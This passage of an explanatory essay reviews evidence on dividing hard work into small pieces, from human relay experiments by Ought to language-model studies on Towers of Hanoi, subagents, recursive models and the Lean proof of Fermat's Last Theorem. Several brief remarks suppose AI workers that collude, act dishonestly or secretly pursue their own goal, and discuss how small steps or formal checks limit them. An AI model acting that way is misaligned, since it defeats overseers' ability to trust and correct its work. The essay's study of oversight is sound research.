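*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment from autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had not seen any of this work before, continued it for the next ten minutes. The relay ended when somebody got the right answer, which the website can check automatically.

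One of the simpler Project Euler problems asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are more than 190 million, too many to list by hand. Suppose a player counts only the sums that use no number above 7. The ones without a 7 use only numbers up to 6, and removing a 7 from each of the others leaves sums that add up to 93. So each count is the total of two easier counts, and a program can work up from the smallest. A player who saw this could explain the rule in a few lines, and the next player could write the code without having had the idea.

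The players started 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and they expected the relay to be much slower. But they did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and many of the relays were short. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems had no more than five players, so each of those got at most 50 minutes. A lone programmer might have failed at many of these in the same time. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

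In one relay, players solved the problem in three attempts because each quickly built on the previous player's work. In another, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by about 0.00000001. The longest relay had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. They had to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one, such as 9876543210. Their program recorded the digits it had met, but one faulty line marked the first digit as missing. A program with that bug would reject 9876543210, because its only 9 is at the front. The bug was still there when the last player finished, because finding it required understanding both the problem and a long program, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

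A player who commented on the write-up remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The player made the most progress when someone earlier had left a job that made sense on its own. For example, one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. Players also began to cross out dead ends and label their notes, and some spent their turns tidying up for the next player.

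John Wentworth heard a harsher account from a participant, who said that the notes were mostly useless, people kept repeating one another's work, and eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. This account matches the others on how much time players lost catching up, but differs on whether their work accumulated. Only four problems were solved, so one strong player could account for most of the successes. In that case, the relay mainly gave a talented programmer a chance to see each problem. Before anyone played, one defender of factored cognition wrote that the fifth person might well just read a problem, work out the answer and ignore the first four people.

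Better notes might help, depending on what they contain. Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) gave people the easier job of checking a division somebody else had made. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations that counted against each step.

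The judges had not read the review, and each judgment covered one step. One judge might see the sub-claims and estimate how likely the main claim was if they were all true. Another might see one sub-claim and the quotations for and against it. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. For comparison, some judges saw only the main claim, and others saw it with quotations but no sub-claims.

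| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Sub-claims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results. The judges who saw only the claim were guessing, yet choosing the pass mark this way raised their accuracy to 55%. For the judges who worked step by step, the best rule nearly gave each judge a veto, because a claim usually failed if even one judge put a step below about 23%. Each claim received about 32 judgments, so few false claims passed, but most true ones failed too. When Ought instead used the middle judge's estimate with a pass mark of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

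The last two rows differ by one true claim and one false one, and some of the judges in the last row had more text to read. So the experiment doesn't show that a second level of division helped. That is a serious gap, because HCH is supposed to become more capable as it gets deeper.

Ought also looked at why judges went wrong. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The sub-claims were that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese Communism, that its reception was politically charged and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Together they seemed to prove the claim, but none of them ruled out the reviewer's real reason for excitement. The second expert could not point out this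 gap, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review stated it.

Other evidence was too spread out to quote. A review called some activists "rich kids" and "brats", which made them sound like schoolchildren. Remarks elsewhere showed that they were adults, but no short quotation did. A paragraph in another review described a nursing-home worker who puts up with a racist, a driver's exhaust fumes and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole favours the film, although hardly any single sentence does. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better. They might, but whoever builds the tree still has to read the whole paragraph to know what conclusion the pieces should support together.

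The experts who divided the task in this study were all Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, had read the entire review, and picked claims that suited a tree of this size. The results are therefore evidence about whether people can check a division made by someone who understands the whole, but not about whether people who see only fragments could have made it.

Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) announced the results. Wei Dai later commented on the post that they did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups. Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2022, partly answers this question. The researchers had found choosing a task about as hard as choosing a method. When an experiment failed, they could not tell whether the method was at fault or whether they should have picked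 a simpler task, and they doubted that their findings would generalize. By then Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant.

### The evidence from companies

Wentworth thought the relay's failure was predictable. In 2022 he argued that anyone who has done intellectual work in a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly people divide it. He called this his gut reaction and said his considered view was kinder, but he had set out much of the reasoning two years earlier.

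Wentworth's *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* (2020) begins with coordination failures such as the American invasion of Grenada, where the army and the marines had incompatible radios. An officer who needed to call the other side of the island had to find a pay phone and connect through a base in the United States. Wentworth then points out that managers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers spend much of their time getting other people to work together and earn a lot, which suggests that the skill is rare.

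High pay for managers is ambiguous evidence, though. Companies pay them well because coordination is difficult, but also because divided work is valuable enough to cover the cost. And better radios would have fixed the problem in Grenada without anyone having to think differently.

Wentworth's *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* (2020) gives a more relevant example. A designer asked an engineer to put one part of a web page at the top and leave everything else where it was. The engineer replied that this would push everything else down. They argued for half an hour before finding out that the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down. Each had understood the request in their own terms. Wentworth uses the word "interface" for whatever translates between two such ways of seeing a thing. Buying petrol needs hardly any translation because the buyer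 can specify the type and the number of litres, but hiring an expert needs a great deal because the customer often can't tell good work from bad.

The case that most resembles oversight is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but neither has the other's knowledge. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually write a much better contract than the two could together. People have had this problem for centuries, along with strong financial reasons to solve it.

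He does not deny that some work divides well, but he argues that a plan to make AI safe by dividing problems needs almost all of them to divide, including their sub-problems, and that a single one where people miss something crucial could spoil the result. If a project has 50 sub-problems and each has an independent 95% chance of dividing well, the chance that all 50 do is only about 8%. A bad division does less damage if somebody notices it, because a person can then tackle that sub-problem whole. The dangerous divisions are the ones that look fine, as the claim about the Chinese film did.

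### Knowledge that has to be in one head

An engineer who commented on Wentworth's argument agreed that ten people can design a better device than any of them could alone. In his experience, they do it by constantly explaining things to one another, until each knows a good deal about the others' work. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely. In his last job he had dealt with algorithms, lasers, chips and customers' requirements, though he wasn't the best person at any of them. He dealt with all four because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm.

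Suppose a worker in a tree gets the question "Which laser under £200 is bright enough for this sensor?" and correctly answers that there isn't one. The solution may be to change the software so that it needs less light. A worker who has seen only a question about lasers won't suggest that. The worker above could ask somebody else whether the software would work with half the light, but only if she knows enough about the software to think of asking.

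A commenter on a different essay makes a similar objection about how one person thinks. A programmer can get by with the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac because she also knows many of the exceptions, and the relevant one comes to mind when she sees a file path or a call to the operating system. The commenter pictures a mind as millions of small routines that do nothing until they recognise something, like colleagues who stay quiet in a meeting until somebody proposes an idea they tried last week. In factored cognition, each worker reports and leaves, so a worker who would have caught a later mistake is no longer there to catch it.

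This objection applies to one kind of organisation, not to decomposition in general. Each routine could be very simple, so the commenter is also describing a team of simple parts, much like Dennett's later view of the brain. Unlike the workers in HCH, the routines have access to the problem as it develops. Homuncular functionalism could therefore be right about minds even if factored cognition fails as a way of working.

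A tree can imitate some of this. With enough workers, it could send every new draft to thousands of them and have each check for one kind of mistake. That would work for exceptions somebody has already listed, but less well for the engineer, whose useful thoughts came from knowing about lasers and algorithms at the same time.

The essay the comment was posted under suggests recognising a good sub-problem by how short its answer is compared with the work of finding it. A chess player might spend an hour on whether to move a bishop, but anyone else only needs to know that the move loses. But the essay's author admitted that people often don't know how to divide a topic until they have thought about it a lot.

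### What the defenders say

Assembly lines and markets show that people can divide some very complicated work. Mathematics often divides well too, because a mathematician can use a theorem without reading its proof. Wentworth accepts all of this, and is more hopeful about splitting up mathematics than problems that involve the physical world. In all three cases, one person can state briefly what the next one needs. But the engineers who laid out an assembly line knew the whole car, and a mathematician has to know which theorems are worth proving.

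The time limits were also harsh. The defender who predicted the relay's difficulties would have been much more optimistic if each player had had half an hour, even on somewhat harder problems. This seems reasonable, because a player who needs eight minutes to read the notes has two minutes left for new work in a ten-minute turn but 22 in a 30-minute turn, eleven times as much. But longer turns also let more of the reasoning stay in one person's head, where nobody can inspect it.

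Companies differ from a tree of copies as well. Wei Dai's point about free labour and shared goals applies here, and the same defender added that a real firm has to train every employee in its procedures, while the designers of a tree can work out a procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth found this persuasive, but thought that people who rely on it should already be testing such procedures. Elicit, for example, can split the question of whether a medical study was double-blind into whether the participants knew which treatment they had and whether the researchers did. Someone who understands clinical trials has to think of those questions, but they can then be reused for thousands of papers. For a new kind of problem, someone has to work out a new division.

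Another commenter objected that Wentworth treated people and their institutions as the only guide to AI, when computer programs or insects might be just as good a guide and would suggest different conclusions. Wentworth answered that many of these proposals train models to imitate people, so the models should inherit people's difficulties. That answer is fair for HCH, where every worker is Hugh, but less fair for a worker who can read ten pages of notes in a second and would never spend a turn catching up.

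Some defenders also pointed to the size of successful companies. One said that nearly all start-ups that sell for more than $100 million have over 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success leads to hiring, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. His better point was that a hundred people can do whatever one person can, since one of them can do all the work. The test is therefore whether they can do it with nobody doing a large share. Companies are poor evidence for either side by that standard, because their employees spend months learning how the business works. Neither their successes nor their failures show what would happen if everyone had 15 minutes.

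### How much a few hundred turns can show

Factored cognition requires that some way of dividing hard problems exists, even if only a huge, well-practised team could use it. Strangers who fail to find one in ten minutes don't refute that. The whole relay had about 288 turns, while a ten-level tree can have tens of thousands of workers. Ought had also tended to choose tasks where success would support a case for safety, rather than ones where failure would show that the idea was hopeless. Goldhaber said afterwards that he could conclude little about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software might each have caused the failure.

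The experiments still count as evidence, though. In both, people did well at steps that made sense alone and badly at steps that depended on the rest of the problem, as the engineer's experience would suggest. They also leave defenders without the result they most need. Ought hoped to show that accuracy rises as trees get deeper, and that a tree with five levels can reliably judge more claims than a tree with two, but its own comparison stopped at two levels and could not show whether two did better than one.

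A more informative relay would keep the same players for several weeks, so they could develop a procedure, and give people working alone the same total time. It would also give half the teams a plan written by someone who had already solved the problem. If only those teams succeeded, that would show that people can carry out hard thinking in small pieces but can't plan it that way. One player wrote the prime-number test in ten minutes without needing to understand the rest of the problem, which is a small reason to expect that result.

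## What happens when language models get small pieces of a task?

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap language model, for each move of a puzzle. Every call received the plan at the start. The calls made 1,048,575 moves in a row without a mistake.

### One move at a time

The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg by moving one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. Three disks take seven moves, ten take 1,023 and 20 take 1,048,575.

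In the earlier experiments that Meyerson and colleagues built on, each leading model had to write out the whole solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models usually solved it with five or six disks but almost never with many more. Even a small error rate is enough to cause this. A model that gets 99% of its moves right has a 37% chance of making 100 moves without an error, and practically no chance of making a million.

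Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, starts a new call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the new position, from which the next call starts. The new position serves the same purpose as the note Turing's clerk left before a break, which said how to carry on. Because each call receives the current position, none has to read a record of all the earlier moves, and reading such a record tends to make models less reliable.

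A call with a short prompt can still return a wrong answer, so MAKER decides each move by vote, repeating the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. The student who had to tell faces from houses used the same rule when she waited until one answer was three glances ahead.

Suppose that each call is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. The wrong sequence contains *k* more wrong votes than right ones, so its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times that of its mirror image. The chance that all *s* moves come out right is therefore:

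*P* = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If *p* is 99%, requiring a lead of two votes would still leave about 107 wrong moves in the 20-disk puzzle. A lead of three would leave about one on average, which gives a 34% chance of a perfect run. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer, so a lead of five would be enough for a puzzle 100 times as long. In practice, gpt-4.1-mini made a mistake about once in 1,000 short answers, and Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three.

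The vote works only because the pieces are small. If one call had to make 1,000 moves and got each right 99% of the time, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right. Hardly any two calls would agree, so a vote could not pick out the right answer.

The calculation assumes that *p* is above one half and that errors are largely independent. If each call were right only 40% of the time and the rest all gave the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three would reduce the chance of a correct move to about 23%, because voting favours the most common answer. And if every call makes the same mistake on a position, asking again doesn't help.

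Both assumptions held well enough. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But move 10,241 of the full run needed 18 votes before the correct answer won. The printed samples show two wrong answers in which the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. Both answers moved disk 13 onto that peg, but one listed it at the bottom of the pile and the other at the top, so MAKER counted them as different.

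MAKER also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) was wrong. In one of them, the model misread the position, repeated the same reasoning, and reached the 2,048-token limit before finishing. Discarding such answers mattered more for the rare positions where several calls went wrong together than for the average error rate.

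### The rule in every prompt

The strategy that every call received has two parts:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

A worker who follows this rule never has to think ahead. Meyerson and colleagues included the rule to separate what they call execution from insight, the ability to work out how to solve a problem.

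The study therefore explains how a system can carry out a million-move solution using calls that can each make one move. A few lines of ordinary code could replace any of these calls. Meyerson and colleagues agree that a short program could also solve the whole puzzle, but they wanted to know how far language models can go without error. The study doesn't explain how a system could plan the work itself, because the researchers supplied the strategy, the decision to make each move a separate piece, and the form of the note that each call leaves for the next.

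The model could probably have produced the strategy itself. Meyerson and colleagues chose it because language models suggest it most often when nobody gives them a strategy. But the puzzle is famous, so a model that suggests the strategy may only be recalling it.

The strategy also shows that voting is a poor check on the plan. It works for any even number of disks, but with 21 disks, the same calls could follow the same rule for more than two million moves, agree on every one, and rebuild the stack on the wrong peg. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that tiny steps could make AI safer, because each call sees very little, has very little influence and would find it hard to collude with the others. That is a reasonable defence against a worker with bad aims, but not against a bad plan, which a worker is less likely to notice when it sees less of the task.

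In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let gpt-4.1-mini make its own plan. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this on each simpler problem before combining the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, well above what the model managed alone. The weak workers found the split themselves, but multiplication is an easy case because school textbooks explain how to divide it up. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems for which no such division exists, or for which finding it would take too much computation.

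### Bridges between steps

Most tasks have no rule for splitting them into a million identical steps. A model that works on such a task as an agent, by running programs and searching the web, has to decide whether to do all of it itself or give parts to subagents, which are separate runs of a language model that each get one part of the task and their own limited context.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, propose looking at which steps depend on which. Suppose an agent has to recommend one of two insurance policies:

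1. Read the first policy.
2. Find its yearly premium.
3. Work out its total cost from the premium and the fees in the policy.
4. Read the second policy.
5. Find its yearly premium.
6. Work out its total cost in the same way.
7. Recommend the cheaper policy.

In a diagram of the task, a line connects two steps whenever the later one needs the earlier one. Steps 1, 2 and 3 are all connected to one another, and so are steps 4, 5 and 6. Only one line runs from the first group to step 7, because the recommendation needs only the first policy's total cost. Yuan and colleagues call such a line a bridge edge, meaning that removing it would split the diagram in two. A subagent could do steps 1 to 3 and report only the total cost.

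If the second insurer promises to charge 10% less than any rival, step 5 needs the result of step 2. That extra line leaves the diagram with no bridges, because two routes now connect the groups. A subagent that reads only the second policy will get the premium wrong.

Splitting at the bridges saves a lot of reading. If one agent does all seven steps and rereads the earlier ones at each step, it rereads 21 steps in total. With a subagent for each policy, the total is eight. Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting at a bridge never increases the amount of rereading if all the steps and their dependencies are known in advance. An agent in the middle of a task doesn't have this information, so it has to predict where the bridges will be. Their method, SAIGE, does this during the task and creates a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. Subagents look up one another's results when they need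 them.

They compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three existing methods for dividing work among agents, using the same model for all of them. The table gives the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong recent model.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Hard tasks on a computer's command line | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
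| NL2Repo Bench | Writing a whole code library from a description | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday tasks for an assistant | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

The existing methods did worse than a single agent on the two programming benchmarks, while SAIGE roughly matched it. Dividing the work usually helped on the other two benchmarks, and helped a great deal on AgentIF-OneDay. The results followed the same pattern with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

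In one failure on Terminal Bench, the task was to build the video game *Doom* to run on a simulated computer. How to build the game depended on the simulator's memory layout, but the work was divided without accounting for that connection. One agent kept changing unrelated settings while another kept rebuilding the game and finding that it didn't run. The engineer found the same kind of hidden connection between lasers and algorithms.

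Adding agents didn't reliably help. In the main comparison, Yuan and colleagues allowed at most four agents and didn't let subagents create subagents. When they relaxed these limits on AgentIF-OneDay, SAIGE's score fell from 71.8 with four agents to 64.0 with six, and to 56.8 with six agents and three levels of agents. The tasks had an average of 2.8 bridges, so most split into only three or four pieces, and a fifth or sixth agent had no natural piece to work on.

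These results provide little evidence about a tree with thousands of workers, because nobody would use one for a task with four pieces. The bridge explanation is also less certain than the scores. Yuan and colleagues identified the bridges after the fact, by judging which steps needed which, and they print detailed diagrams for only one run from each of two benchmarks. Their summary is also confusing. They write that subagents suit "sparse bridge-edge structures", but they found more bridges in the tasks that divided well. These statements are consistent if "sparse" refers to the dependencies between steps, because a diagram with fewer lines tends to have more bridges.

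### When a team does worse than one agent

An earlier and larger comparison found the same dependence on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team on six benchmarks. Its nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents worked alone or in small teams. Some teams had a coordinator, some let their agents talk to each other, some had both and some had neither. Every arrangement had the same total computation budget.

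The largest gain came from financial analysis, where a team with a coordinator raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined what they found. The largest loss came from PlanCraft, a benchmark in which agents make objects in the game *Minecraft*. A single agent succeeded 57% of the time, but a team whose members worked separately succeeded only 17%. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

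Kim and colleagues give an example from PlanCraft of making a wall out of a stone called diorite. An agent working alone did this in three steps. It looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team with a coordinator split the work among three agents, with one researching the recipe, another checking what materials were available and a third making the wall. The research took no time, and the check was unnecessary because every agent could already see the materials. The team used its budget on messages about the task.

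They also report that, as a rule of thumb, extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This fits their results on a set of real programming problems, where single agents averaged 52% and every kind of team did slightly worse. But on Terminal Bench, teams with a coordinator did worse even though single agents averaged only 34%. Their statistical model also accounts for only about 37% of the variation when they test it on combinations that weren't used to fit it, and the 45% figure comes from language models that are now more than a year old.

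Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often the agents failed, and are based on records of what the agents wrote. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification figure also did not help predict success once the analysis accounted for other measures.

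The separate agents did badly partly because the system joined their answers together without comparing them. MAKER's calls also worked separately, but each answer was so short that many were identical, and a vote could remove the errors. Two agents who each write a page about a company's finances will almost never write the same page, so somebody has to read both and judge between them.

The equal budgets make this a good test of whether dividing the work is efficient, but a poor test of HCH, which assumes that labour is free and so would let a tree of copies waste two workers on every wall. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks only at cost. It finds that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, though total use kept rising as teams grew. That may help someone paying for the agents, but it doesn't show whether the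 applications were any better.

### Models that write their own divisions

Extra levels of delegation sometimes help. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model handle a long text without reading all of it. The text is stored in a programming environment, and the model at first sees little more than the text's length and opening words. It then writes code that splits the text, passes the pieces to other model calls and combines their outputs. Those calls can split their own pieces in the same way, up to a fixed number of levels.

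Ought's participants could attach a whole novel to a question without having read it. This is the same idea, except that a program handles the links. Two lines of code can send a sub-question about every line of a book, which is far more than a person could write.

In one of the tests, OOLONG-Pairs, a model has to find all the pairs of entries in a long list that meet some condition. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, so a model can't find the answer by skimming. The table gives the scores out of 100 for two models. When GPT-5 was the main model, the weaker GPT-5-mini answered the sub-questions.

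| Arrangement | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Code, but no calls to other models | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 58.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | 21.1 |

In the GPT-5 column, the score rises with every level, which is close to the result Ought hoped for and never got. But much of the improvement came from letting GPT-5 write code, which raised its score from almost nothing to 43.9 without dividing the work among models. The test also has only 20 questions.

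The Qwen3-Coder column shows that adding levels can lower the score of a model that makes many mistakes. Qwen3-Coder often made errors in the code it wrote, and each added level required it to write more. On questions about large programs, its score fell from 66 with no calls to other models to 44 with three levels of calls. GPT-5 also did worse on these questions with three levels than with two. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a partial replication with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports that adding levels could make models overthink and send redundant sub-questions, which took much longer and used far more tokens.

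A different test, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the most useful result on who supplies the plan. They gave GPT-5.2 hard problems made up of many smaller ones that depend on each other. They compared the model alone, the model with code and one level of calls, and the same setup with hints about how to divide each kind of problem.

| Problems | Model alone | Choosing its own divisions | With hints |
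|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In chess and logic, GPT-5.2 did very well when it chose how to divide the problems. In mathematics and computer science, it would have done far better without dividing them. Hints turned both of those losses into modest gains, even though the same model still answered the sub-questions. So the workers were good enough, and the bad results came from the plan. The relay of human programmers lacked this comparison between teams that are given a plan and teams that have to find one.

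Models can learn to plan better. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 records of a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder, dividing up texts. Qwen3-8B's scores on their four main tests rose by a median of 28%, even though the records came from unrelated tasks. It learned this skill by imitating a model that already had it, so in the terms used for the bakery, the training relocated the ability to plan without explaining it.

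Later work builds the division of a problem into how a model generates text. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that can pause, open a fresh context for a sub-problem and return with only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how to train such a model. The model sees only its current sub-problem, much as Ought's participants saw only their own workspaces. It still has to learn when to open a new context and what question to put in it.

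### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,500 pieces

The largest of these projects had strong workers, a plan people had published decades earlier and a checker that accepts no errors. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how a team of agents running the company's model Claude rewrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Working largely without human help, the agents produced 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days.

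The agents followed a published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so they didn't have to discover why the theorem is true. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on his own formal proof, identifies their source as Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what this kind of translation can now achieve.

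The agents did some of the planning too, because they had to turn a proof written for mathematicians into one that a computer could check. A published proof leaves out thousands of steps that its readers can fill in, and Lean requires every one. With so little human guidance, the agents must have worked out most of the 29,500 theorems on their own.

The agents also needed a way to keep track of the whole proof. 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news report on the project, says that the first teams of agents proved some results quickly but lost track of the whole as it grew. Excluding routine code, their work makes up only about 7% of the finished proof. The project recovered when the agents moved to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, describes a single tree of mathematical statements linked by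 Lean proofs. Agents could see from the tree which theorems already had proofs and which ones others were waiting for. Each theorem also had a description in ordinary language, so that agents could find and reuse it.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database, so specialised software was not essential. But the second run also used a different model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and therefore doesn't show how much of the organisation a better model still needs.

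Mathematics suits this kind of teamwork because a theorem has exact assumptions and an exact conclusion. If a theorem covers only positive numbers, Lean rejects any attempt to apply it to a negative one. The designer and the engineer who argued about a web page for half an hour had no such check to show them that they meant different things.

The checking is even more important. An argument with 29,500 necessary steps is extremely unstable, so debate between two models would do little to help find a flaw. Lean checks every step instead of sampling them or estimating how likely they are to be correct. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps. Anthropic also used a program to confirm that the final theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean's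 main library.

Someone who trusts Lean and can read that last statement therefore doesn't have to trust the agents. A careless or dishonest agent couldn't have made the conclusion false, because Lean would have rejected a false step. None of the other studies had a check like this during the work, although benchmarks scored the results afterwards.

| Study | Workers | Who made the plan | What checked the pieces |
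|---|---|---|---|
| Meyerson and colleagues, Towers of Hanoi | Weak | The researchers, in every prompt | Votes among repeated calls |
| Yuan and colleagues | Strong | The agents, as they went along | Reports of success or failure from subagents |
| Kim and colleagues | Weak to fairly strong | The agents, with a coordinator in some teams | The coordinator or the other agents, if anyone |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fairly strong, with weaker helpers | The model in charge, sometimes with hints | The model in charge |
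| Anthropic | Very strong | Mathematicians in outline, the agents in detail | Lean |

The proof is good evidence that people can rely on work they could never read, done by agents they have no particular reason to trust. It is much weaker evidence that weak workers can form a capable system, which was the original hope of factored cognition. Anthropic used a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which generated about six billion tokens, and nobody has shown that a team of models like gpt-4.1-mini could have produced the proof.

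The method also requires a precise statement of what the finished work should establish. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this statement takes one line, and mathematicians agree on it. To use Lean to check whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goal, somebody would have to turn that question into a mathematical statement, then show that the statement is true of the actual model and not just of a simplified description.
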